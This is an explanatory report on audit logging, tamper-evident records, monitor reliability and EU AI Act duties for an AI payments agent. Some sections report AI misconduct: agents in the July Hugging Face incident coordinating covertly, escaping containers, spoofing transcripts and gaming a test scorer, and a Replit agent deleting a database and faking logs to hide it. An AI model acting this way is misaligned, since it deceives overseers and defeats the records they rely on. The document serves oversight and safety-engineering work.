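If a forger changes the account in payment 2 but doesn't change the hashes, an examiner who recalculates them will get e07d where the record has 51ab. If the forger corrects that hash too, the one for payment 3 will no longer match. But a forger who can write to the whole record can recalculate every hash from payment 2 onwards in moments, making the chain consistent again. Only an examiner who already knows that the last hash used to be b83f will notice.

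Level 3 adds digital signatures. The company signs entries, or batches of them, with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the private key can recalculate the hashes but can't sign the new ones. But whoever controls the key can rewrite the record and sign it again, so a valid signature doesn't rule out that the key's holder also signed a different version.

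An intruder may also steal the key. To limit the damage, cryptographers have the logging machine derive a new key after each entry, using a calculation that nobody can reverse, and delete the old one. Someone who breaks in on Thursday then can't forge Wednesday's entries. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that several well-known schemes of this kind still let the intruder cut off the end of the log. Each hash depends only on earlier entries, so the chain is still valid without its last five entries. An intruder most wants to remove those last entries because they show the break-in.

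Ma and Tsudik combine all the signatures into a single running signature and erase the separate ones. A thief who deletes the last entries then can't work out the earlier running signature that would match the shortened record. A simpler precaution is to write an entry every minute even if nothing has happened, so that a record that stops at 14:10 is visibly incomplete by 14:15. One extra entry a minute would add little load for a payments company, though Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes resources.

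### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

Checking a long hash chain is slow. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that an examiner might need 800 MB of data to confirm that one event belongs to a chain of 80 million, compared with 3 KB under their own design.

A company can use a Merkle tree to prove to an examiner that a payment is in its audit record. The software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. For the proof, the company gives the examiner the payment's entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The examiner hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash and hashes the pair, then repeats this at each level and checks that the final hash equals the root.

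A tree of 1,048,576 (2 to the power 20) entries has 20 levels, so the proof consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. At ten entries per payment, the agent would take about ten months to fill this tree.

A proof of this kind shows that an entry is in one version of the record, but the company could still have had a different version last week. The examiner therefore also needs a proof that the new version contains the old one unchanged.

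Suppose the examiner kept the root from Monday, when the record had three entries, and the root from Tuesday, when it had seven. The company sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The examiner can recalculate Monday's root from the hashes that cover entries 1 to 3, and Tuesday's root from all five. If both match the roots the examiner kept, nobody changed the first three entries between Monday and Tuesday.

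All this depends on the examiner having an old root that the company couldn't have altered, so the company should regularly send its current root, called a checkpoint, to an outside party. The payments company could send one every hour to its bank and its accountants. If someone later rewrote January's entries, the new record would not match the checkpoints that the bank and accountants already hold.

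The best-known system of this kind protects web browsing. Browsers check a website's identity with digital certificates, and a dishonest or careless issuer can issue a false one. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed public logs of certificates so that anyone could audit the issuers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the successor specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, in 2021. According to that specification, if a log has promised to include a certificate and can't later prove that it did, the failure is evidence that the log is at fault. An earlier IETF draft adds that comparing roots exposes a log that shows different versions to different people.

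Someone has to compare the roots that different parties receive. Two years after the original proposal, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) observed in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* that browsers and other users still had no way to verify that a log was behaving consistently. The payments company has an easier task, because its bank and its accountants can check once a month that they received the same roots.

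A checkpoint protects only the entries recorded before it. With hourly checkpoints, the entries for about 60 payments are exposed at any time, and a forger who acts quickly could alter or delete them. Adding a checkpoint every minute reduces that to about one payment. For the same reason, the company can't repair an old record by signing it late. As Nian and colleagues explain, a signature added in March doesn't show whether someone edited the January entries in February.

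Crosby and Wallach assume that the party keeping the log is completely untrustworthy and that at least one auditor is honest. If nobody audits the log, they write, tampering goes undetected. They also don't claim to prevent the log's destruction. If someone wipes the storage, the checkpoints will prove that something is missing but won't restore the missing data, so the company needs copies elsewhere.

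### What recording costs, and what survives without it

Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a program from the same research group. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained entry recording the call, its output and the decision.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Nobody would notice this delay, since a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. An ordinary payment involves three tool calls, which would add about 25 milliseconds in total. Speed is therefore a weak reason for not keeping a level 3 record.

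Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results are harder to transfer. By the formula used for the payments monitor, blocking all 48 attacks is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%, but only for attacks like those in the set. The harmless calls were routine operations such as database queries and file reads. At a 1.2% false-flag rate, the payments agent would trigger about 360 false flags a month, more than its monitor produces.

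This test doesn't show that an investigator could reach a verdict from the entries. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system, and that Aegis identifies the immediate caller but not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

Their evidence that most agents lack good records is indirect. They scanned six open-source agent projects and counted 617 security problems, reasoning that an insecure system can't produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a security scan doesn't measure records, and only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, their tool classed 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false alarms.

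One method lets an auditor work out which agent wrote which part of a joint text without any logs. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key, much like a watermark, and the auditor uses the keys to attribute the text. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly.

When Nian and colleagues removed all the agents' identifiers, the method scored only 22% to 24% on agent-level attribution, though the comparison methods scored 0% to 4%. They tested accidental damage to the text, but not deliberate attempts to erase the pattern.

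The payments company could perhaps use this method to find out which sub-agent wrote a misleading email to a supplier. It couldn't learn who approved a payment, because a clerk's click leaves no pattern in a text. The company would also have had to set up the pattern before the logs went missing, and it would do better to use that preparation to keep a second copy of the logs.

### What records made possible after the July incident

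*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the largest published reconstruction of agents' behaviour, and it covers the breach of Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to be isolated from the others. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they shared. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

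The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They could follow how the attack grew out of earlier projects by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Network logs alone could have shown the break-in but probably not this motive, and the motive affects the choice of remedy. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped more than hiding the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that were looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task.

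The investigators also measured how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The rest was lost, partly because the agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) had been resetting. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. For a payments company with a 60-minute hold, missing times alone could make it impossible to tell whether a control had worked in time.

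The message board was also a weak record because someone might have altered it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, and Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They considered it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board but couldn't rule it out. They could have checked the board for changes if a separate log had received each message as it arrived, with regular checkpoints.

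OpenAI also decided what the investigators could see. They had no direct access to its infrastructure. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Later they received 1,196 that matched a simple search for use of the message board, and they substantially revised their report as they saw more. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that no redaction affected their conclusions except where noted. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

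This was still far more access than outsiders usually get. But a reviewer of the payments company should choose the entries to inspect from the full list rather than accept a selection.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about 400,000 dollars in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the model lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The value of such long records as evidence therefore depends on how reliably the AI agents read them.

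### What an intact record does not prove

Wijk and colleagues also found false entries. Some agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carries out tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would be harder to find.

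A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were false when the software wrote them. Every hash would have matched, and the signatures would have been valid. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge the same limitation in their own design, since a malicious participant can insert garbage and the log will preserve it unchanged.

The payments company should therefore record each payment at the payment service, where the agent can't interfere, and compare it with the agent's own trace. Even then, an entry that names Khan as the approver proves only that someone used Khan's login.

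An intact record can also be incomplete. The chain shows that nobody removed an entry after the logging software wrote it, but an action that never reached that software leaves no gap. As with the monitor's coverage, only an outside source such as the bank's list of payments can reveal the missing action.

A good record may also go unread. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and that Services Australia, the agency concerned, received no notification until 10 September. OpenAI's logs, however detailed, were no use to the agency for those 12 weeks.

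### When the record contains only the agent's word

An audit record can meet every technical requirement and still consist mostly of what the agent reported about itself. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 32 cases in which an AI system wrongly claimed that its output was correct or its task complete. They count one as disputed. They required each of the other 31 to have a dated public incident, a claim of success, known facts that contradicted the claim, and two independent sources.

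In 13 of the 32 cases, the system made something up. Eight cases produced a broken result, five had harmful side effects, four were only partly complete, and in two the system gamed the measure of success. In one well-known case, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a database during a code freeze (a ban on software changes), then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. An audit that relied on those logs would have confirmed the agent's false account.

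Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence, which a program can check against something outside the agent, from soft evidence, which is only as reliable as the model's own statements. They name a minimum check for each case. Looking up a citation would have exposed eight of the false claims, capturing logs another eight, and running a test another seven. Most of the rest needed a person's approval or a check of an outside system's state. For the payments agent, hard evidence of a paid invoice would be the payment service's confirmation and a match between the account and the supplier register.

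This audit doesn't measure how often agents make false claims, because Ng and colleagues included only failures. Many of the cases involve chatbots rather than agents that act, and it is the researchers' own judgement that a particular check would have worked. They also acknowledge that a check made before an agent is allowed to report success comes too late to prevent the deletion of a database.

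The cases show that claims of success were often easy to refute. Yet of the 12 agent systems and test environments that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 captured tool output but only two documented a rule that the agent must produce such evidence before its work counts as finished, and one of those two was a benchmark, not a product. Most of the others collected useful evidence but left users to check it themselves.

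Whether a log entry counts as hard evidence depends on whether the agent could have influenced it. Ng and colleagues are too optimistic when they contrast an agent's unreliable account of itself with a complete, tamper-evident log of its tool calls, which they take to reflect what the agent did. The July transcripts were also logs of tool calls, and some of those calls were fake.

### Do records come too late to matter?

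Audit records do not stop payments. A critic could reasonably say that the company should spend its money on a better monitor instead, since a record becomes useful only after the harm is done.

The critic is right about any single loss, so the record is not listed among the controls in the wrong-account branch. But the payments agent makes about ten wrong payments every month, and some of them have the same cause. Suppose staff trace three of the ten to one supplier's invoice layout and correct the way the software reads it. The agent then makes seven wrong payments a month and, with the other controls unchanged, the number that become irrevocable falls from about 0.9 to 0.6. To count this reduction in its safety case, the company needs to claim that it corrects the faults it traces, and to support the claim with evidence that past faults did not come back.

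METR wants investigators of AI incidents to assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then, the people involved may have forgotten details and the agent may be running on a different model, so investigators will depend on the records the company kept.

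Records are necessary even with better blocking. Nian and colleagues observe that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. Aegis uses the same interception to block actions and to record them, so the company wouldn't have to choose between the two.

The objection is strongest for harms that must not happen even once. If the first failure could kill people, later corrections can't make up for the deaths, and whoever writes the safety case shouldn't count the record as protection against that failure. At most, the record can preserve near misses, which may show that a control is weakening while there is still time to repair it.

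### Privacy, retention and erasure

A record detailed enough for investigators also contains confidential information about other people. The payments record contains bank details, invoices and the names of sole traders. It also shows how quickly and accurately each clerk answers alerts, which managers could use for purposes the staff never agreed to.

Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, expects organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, which conflicts with keeping detailed audit records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and mention redaction, restricted access and selective recording as possible answers, but they don't establish which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

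Erasure also creates a technical problem. If the company deletes a supplier's personal details from an entry in a hash chain, an examiner can't distinguish the deletion from tampering. The company can avoid this by keeping the details in a separate store and putting only their hash in the chain. Deleting the details then leaves the chain intact.

The hash can still reveal the details, because there are few enough possible account numbers that a computer could hash them all and look for the match. The company should therefore mix a long random number into each hash, and delete that number along with the details.

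Crosby and Wallach's log server can label entries, for example with a date after which the company no longer needs them, and delete whole entries that meet an agreed condition. It can then prove that it deleted no others. This at least stops a company from using its privacy policy as a pretext for removing an embarrassing entry.

Neither technique lets an investigator read deleted records. Once the company has deleted the approver's name, an investigator can't tell whether that payment followed the rule about approving one's own orders, just as if nobody had recorded the name. If the company had deleted bank details after 30 days, it couldn't have told the supplier who wrote in March where January's payment went.

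Complaints can take a month or two to arrive, so the company has a practical reason to keep account numbers for longer than that, apart from any legal requirement. It has less reason to keep the full text of every invoice in the audit record, because a hash is enough to show later that the accounts department's copy is the one the agent read.

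## Estimating what the controls achieve together

In tests with seeded faults, the payments company's monitor flagged 95% of wrong payments in time. In drills, staff and the payment service cancelled 90% of the flagged payments before the hold ended. The company can combine these results to estimate its residual risk, which here is the number and cost of wrong payments that still reach the bank.

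### From two test results to a monthly loss

The agent addresses about 10 payments a month to a wrong account. The monitor flags 95% of them, and staff cancel 90% of those in time, so the chain stops 85.5%. The rest reach the bank:

10 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 1.45 a month

The managers accepted an average of one, so the wrong-account claim fails on the company's best estimate. With the pessimistic bounds from the same tests (92.4% for the monitor and 81% for the drills), the chain stops only about 75% of wrong payments, and about 2.5 a month get through. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

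The agent can't pay more than 5,000 euros without approval. The average monthly loss is therefore at most 7,250 euros on the best estimate and about 12,600 on the pessimistic one. Most invoices are smaller than the limit, so the real loss is probably lower. These figures exclude wrong payments above the limit that a person approved, which need a separate estimate.

A single month can be much worse than the average. If wrong payments occur independently and average 1.45 a month, about one month in 17 will have four or more, and four could cost 20,000 euros.

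The drill result is roughly what engineers expect of people. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly on about one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the failure rate may fall to one in 100. The company's tree requires about one in 25, so the company would have to show that it takes more care than usual.

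The audit record has no percentage of its own in this calculation, but a damaged record would make the other percentages less certain. If 10 of the monitor's 285 timely alerts had no trustworthy timestamp, the company would know only that the monitor flagged between 275 and 285 of the 300 faults in time. The estimate would then range from 1.45 to 1.75 wrong payments a month.

### What each improvement would buy

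The same calculation lets the company compare possible changes:

| Change | Wrong payments reaching the bank each month | Most the company would lose in an average month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 7,250 euros |
| The monitor flags 99% instead of 95% | 1.09 | 5,450 euros |
| The monitor flags everything | 1.00 | 5,000 euros |
| The payment limit falls to 2,500 euros | 1.45 | 3,625 euros |
| Flagged payments stay on hold until someone clears them | about 0.66 | about 3,300 euros |

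Halving the limit also halves the bound on the loss. With the pessimistic figures, the bound falls from about 12,600 to 6,300 euros. Even a perfect monitor would reduce the bound by less than a third, because staff would still respond late to one alert in ten.

With the lower limit, people would have to approve every payment between 2,500 and 5,000 euros, and they may do it badly. If three of the ten wrong payments fall in that range and approvers let two of them through, the bound is about 4,000 euros instead of 3,625, which is still a large improvement. However, the lower limit still doesn't support the claim in the tree, because that claim is about the number of wrong payments, not the amount in euros. The managers would have to decide whether they care about the number or the amount.

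The estimate in the last row depends on why the six drills failed. In five of them, staff acted too late, which wouldn't matter if the payment stayed on hold. In the sixth, the payment service didn't carry out the order in time, and the estimate counts this as a loss. The estimate also assumes that nobody clears a wrong payment by mistake, but people sometimes will when waiting suppliers put them under pressure.

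### The time budget

The median delay is 15 minutes for noticing a wrong payment, 20 for deciding and 5 for cancelling. These add up to 40 minutes, but slow cases can still exceed the 60-minute harm window and lose money, because half of the delays at each stage are longer than the median.

The company can't solve this by adding up a high percentile for each step. Suppose each step takes two hours in 4% of cases, and otherwise the monitor takes at most 20 minutes, staff at most 30 and the payment service at most 5. If the delays are independent, the chain misses the deadline in 11.5% of cases (1 − 0.96³), because one slow step is enough. Yet the 95th percentiles add up to at most 55 minutes, which makes it look as if the chain misses the deadline in at most 5% of cases.

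Adding percentiles can also make a chain look slower than it is. If the 95th percentiles for three steps were 25, 40 and 10 minutes, their sum would be 75 minutes, but if the steps were independent, all three would be that slow only about once in 8,000 cases. A network fault that delays everything might make them all slow at once. The separate percentiles don't show whether the company's delays are independent or have a common cause.

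The company therefore has to time the whole chain in a single test. Its monitor tests ended at the alert and its drills began there, so neither covered the full hour. The clock should start when the agent sends a wrong payment planted for the test and stop when the payment service confirms the cancellation. If the alert comes after five minutes, staff then have 50 minutes to decide, and the test counts that time.

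Whole-chain tests can also need fewer cases. If 29 tests in a row succeed, the company has shown with 95% confidence that the chain stops at least 90% of wrong payments of the kinds tested. But the chain would have to stop considerably more than 90% to have a good chance of passing. If it stopped 91%, it would pass all 29 tests only about 6% of the time.

Nuclear engineers are more cautious about human response times. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. For slower faults, a plant's safety case should normally allow operators 30 minutes from the first indication before it relies on them to act. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an alarm, when they are stressed and don't yet understand the situation.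 It didn't derive the 30 minutes from measurements of how long operators need.

For a wrong payment sent at 10:00, the alert must arrive by 10:20. Under ONR's rule, the company could then rely on a staff decision only from 10:50, even if staff usually decide by 10:40. The cancellation would finish by 10:55, five minutes before the money leaves, so the sequence in the tree is possible. If the monitor took 26 minutes to raise the alert, the cancellation would not finish until 11:01, after the money had left.

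ONR developed the rule with power reactors in mind and accepts that it may have limited value in simpler facilities. It gives the example of a crane driver, who can respond sooner because the fault is obvious and the right action is always to stop. Cancelling a payment is nearly as simple once a clerk has decided to do it, but working out whether a supplier really changed banks is more like the reactor operator's task.

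ONR also recommends checking for cliff edges, where a small delay has a large effect, such as the end of the hold. InstMC, a professional body for measurement and control engineers, treats the margin before such a deadline as how much a response can slow down before the protection fails. In a chemical plant, responses slow down because valves stick and sensors become sluggish. In the payments company, a growing number of invoices or the loss of an experienced clerk could use up five minutes of margin without any single change looking dangerous.

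### Common-cause failure

The company might buy a second monitor, so that a wrong payment escapes only if both miss it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that if a single safety technique fails 1% of the time, using several could reduce the chance of total failure to one in ten billion, but only if they fail independently.

If each monitor misses 5% of wrong payments and their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose that two of those five percentage points have a shared cause, such as an invoice format that neither can read. Both monitors miss those cases every time, and the other three points are independent:

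0.02 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%

That is more than eight times the first figure. With ten wrong payments a month, both monitors would miss one about every five months instead of one every 40 months. A third monitor with the same weakness would barely help, because the joint miss rate can't fall below 2%.

Safety engineers call the shared portion of the failures the beta factor, which is 40% here. Even a beta factor of 10% would raise the joint miss rate to 0.7%, nearly three times the independent figure. To find shared causes, the company can ask what would disable both monitors at once:

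- The same model family: both monitors accept the same well-forged letterhead.
- The same log pipeline: the software that feeds both monitors drops an entry, so neither sees the payment.
- The same credentials: one expired login cuts both off from the supplier register.
- The same on-call person: both alerts reach a clerk who is at lunch.

The chemical industry has strict rules about the last of these. Engineers there use layers of protection analysis, which starts with how often a dangerous event would begin and reduces that frequency for each safeguard. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains that each layer must be independent of the others, complete the whole "detect – think – do" sequence by itself, and have auditable records to support it. HSE gives no separate credit to an operator who relies on the control system's own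 sensor and alarm, operates another layer's equipment, or has other demands on their time.

By these rules, two monitors that alert the same clerk do not count as two layers, and the company cannot claim any credit without its audit records. HSE also prefers safeguards that work without continued power or other services. By that standard, holding a payment until someone releases it is safer than sending it unless someone stops it.

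The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that uncertainty in models of common-cause failures can lead engineers to overestimate such failures. A company that assumed two monitors would always fail together might reject the second one, even if it would have caught a different kind of fault.

### How independent AI monitors are likely to be

Using different suppliers doesn't make components independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by five AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial common-mode failure.

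Models that judge text also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

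The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Here that is about 2.2. The invented example of two monitors that jointly miss 2.1% also implies a correlation of 0.39, so it isn't an extreme case.

More capable models may be worse in this respect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, two monitors that each miss 5% of cases would both miss 2.9%.

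The evidence on whether using a model from a different developer helps is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among frontier models. Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones, at 0.07. Two monitors with a 5% miss rate and that correlation would both miss only 0.6% of cases, but the smaller models were much less accurate, so a monitor built on one would probably miss more than 5%. Switching to a different kind of AI judge may not be enough either, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two kinds.

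None of these studies tested monitors of AI agents. In some of the language tasks, people also disagreed about the right answer, so the correlations may be lower where a payment is simply right or wrong. To measure the correlation between its monitors, the company should give both the same seeded faults and count how many both miss. A second check that uses other information, such as the bank's comparison of the account holder's name with the supplier's, will probably help more than another model reading the same invoice.

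### Where the arithmetic fails

Multiplying 95% by 90% treats every payment as average. The company's results might really look like this:

| | Last days of the month | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all payments | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong payments flagged in time | 83% | 98% |
| Flagged payments cancelled in time | 66% | 96% |
| Wrong payments stopped | 55% | 94% |

The overall rates are still 95% and 90%. If wrong payments are spread evenly, about 1.4 a month get through, slightly fewer than before, because some late alerts fall on days when staff would have been too late anyway. But suppliers may also send their most confusing invoices at the end of the month. If half the wrong payments are made then, about 2.6 a month get through. A fraudster who knew the company's routine would send forged invoices only on those days, and 45% of them would succeed.

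The number of wrong payments is also uncertain. If "10 a month" comes from a single month's count, the average could be as high as 17 at the 95% level. With the pessimistic rates for the controls, about 4.3 a month would then reach the bank, costing up to about 21,000 euros. Changing the software that reads invoices could raise the fault rate again without affecting any control.

Seeded faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. If the monitor catches 95% of the seeded faults but only 80% of the agent's real errors, 2.8 wrong payments a month get through. This gap could easily occur if the monitor and the agent use related models.

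An agent might behave differently under test as well, for example because the test suppliers have odd names or the amounts are suspiciously round. The fault rate in a trial would then be a poor guide to the rate in live use. The company can make its test invoices look like ordinary ones and count faults in real operation. If the company is worried that the agent might deliberately misbehave, it shouldn't use average rates, since such an agent could wait until the controls are weakest.

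Rare, severe harms are the hardest to include in the estimate. Suppose that once in ten years, a fault makes the agent send a full hour's payments to one wrong account and nobody notices in time. The loss could be 300,000 euros, or 2,500 euros a month on average. A small company might not survive that loss, even though the monthly average is well below the 7,250 euros from ordinary errors. The ten-year frequency is also a guess, because 300 seeded faults and 60 drills can't establish it. If the payment service capped the total sent to any one account in a day, it would limit this loss however often the fault occurred.

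### The debate over numerical estimates

Numbers like these are controversial in safety cases for AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in part of an argument that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components, whether they multiplied the confidences (0.993⁷ is about 0.95) or added the doubts (7 × 0.7% is 4.9%). They suspect that this would be very hard to achieve, especially for components about the future.

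This kind of confidence is separate from the rates in the payments example. If the company claimed that no more than 2.5 wrong payments a month reach the bank, a reviewer would still have to judge how likely that claim is to be true. The claim depends on the seeded faults being realistic, the supplier register being correct, the hold never ending early and several other conditions. If there were seven independent conditions and the reviewer were 95% confident in each, the reviewer would be only about 70% confident that all of them hold.

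Supporters of numerical estimates can argue that they show where losses come from. Without the calculation, the payments company might have spent its budget on a better monitor and never noticed that late responses cause two thirds of its losses. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce credible figures but still recommend estimating them, because doing so makes people examine their doubts systematically. They also note that a developer may be able to justify a modest numerical claim, such as a limit on the probability of a given loss, more confidently than a claim that there is no risk.

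Critics worry that people will produce an estimate instead of thinking through the problem. Chambers reports that in the petrochemical industry, focusing on estimates of human reliability can distract engineers from finding barriers against the errors. He also found optimistic claims about operators, figures taken from unrelated sites, and assessments done without anyone studying the actual task. An AI company could make the same mistakes and would have less historical data to reveal them.

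Barrett and colleagues suggest that AI models could act as the experts who estimate the probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But if nine models can provide little more information than two independent judges, agreement among AI experts is weak evidence that their estimate is right.

Nuclear practice combines the two approaches. ONR accepts best estimates of operators' response times in probabilistic analysis, but it also applies the 30-minute rule regardless of how fast operators claim they can respond. The payments company could do the same. It has test results and monthly counts for ordinary wrong payments, so a range of 1.45 to 2.5, with its assumptions stated, is useful evidence. It has no such data for the 300,000-euro hour, so there the safety case should rely on the daily cap and on tests that the payment service enforces that cap.

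## What laws and official guidance require

The most detailed binding rules on logging, monitoring and stopping AI systems are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but most of them would not apply to the payments agent. The Act reserves these duties for high-risk systems. Some are AI components that affect the safety of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are systems for uses listed in an annex, including recruitment, marking exams, scoring people's creditworthiness and border control. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so even an agent that can pay out 50 million euros a month without anyone's approval is not high-risk.

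The company could still come under these rules by accident. Its audit record shows how quickly and accurately each clerk answers alerts. If the company used an AI system to rate its clerks from that record, that system would be high-risk, because evaluating workers' performance is a listed use.

Companies also have more time than the Act originally gave them. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

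### The AI Act's duties for each control

The Act is still a useful comparison. If the payments agent were high-risk, the company would have the duties of both a provider, because it built the system, and a deployer, because it uses the system.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to finding risks and major changes, monitoring after release, or the deployer's own supervision. The article lists specific fields, including who verified each result, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. For other systems, a provider could arguably meet the wording with a record that omits the approver's name, which would leave an investigator unable to tell whether Khan had approved the payment for Khan's own order.

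Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. That would be long enough for the supplier who asked in March about a January payment, but an accountant who examines a whole year's payments the following January could find that the company has already deleted the entries for the first half of the year.

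Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The "safe state" is the most demanding part of this requirement. If staff end the agent's process while 60 payments, some of them wrong, continue to the bank, a reviewer could reasonably say the system is not in a safe state. But the article sets no time limit or success rate, so a provider could cite a stop procedure that nobody has tried under pressure.

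Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority would have helped the two clerks in the drills who lost time waiting for a manager. Training is less certain to help, judging by Wu and colleagues' survey of developers.

For observability, Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. These two articles come closest to requiring anyone to read the logs. But neither sets a minimum rate for detecting faults, and a company whose monitor misses most faults will see few problems in its data.

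The Act requires companies to do more than install equipment. Under Article 9, providers must also identify the risks, test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and judge the residual risk acceptable. A provider that did this well would have much of the material for a safety case. However, the provider chooses the thresholds, and for most of the listed uses it also assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

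### When a company has to report an incident

Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident to a national authority once they have established that their system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A single 4,000-euro payment to the wrong account probably would not qualify, so the payments company could lose money this way every month without having to report it.

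The reporting deadline runs from when somebody becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI took 22 days to discover one of its July incidents. If that had been a serious incident under rules already in force, a report 15 days after discovery, and 37 days after the event, would still have met the deadline. A company with poor monitoring therefore discovers fewer incidents that it must report, and can report them later.

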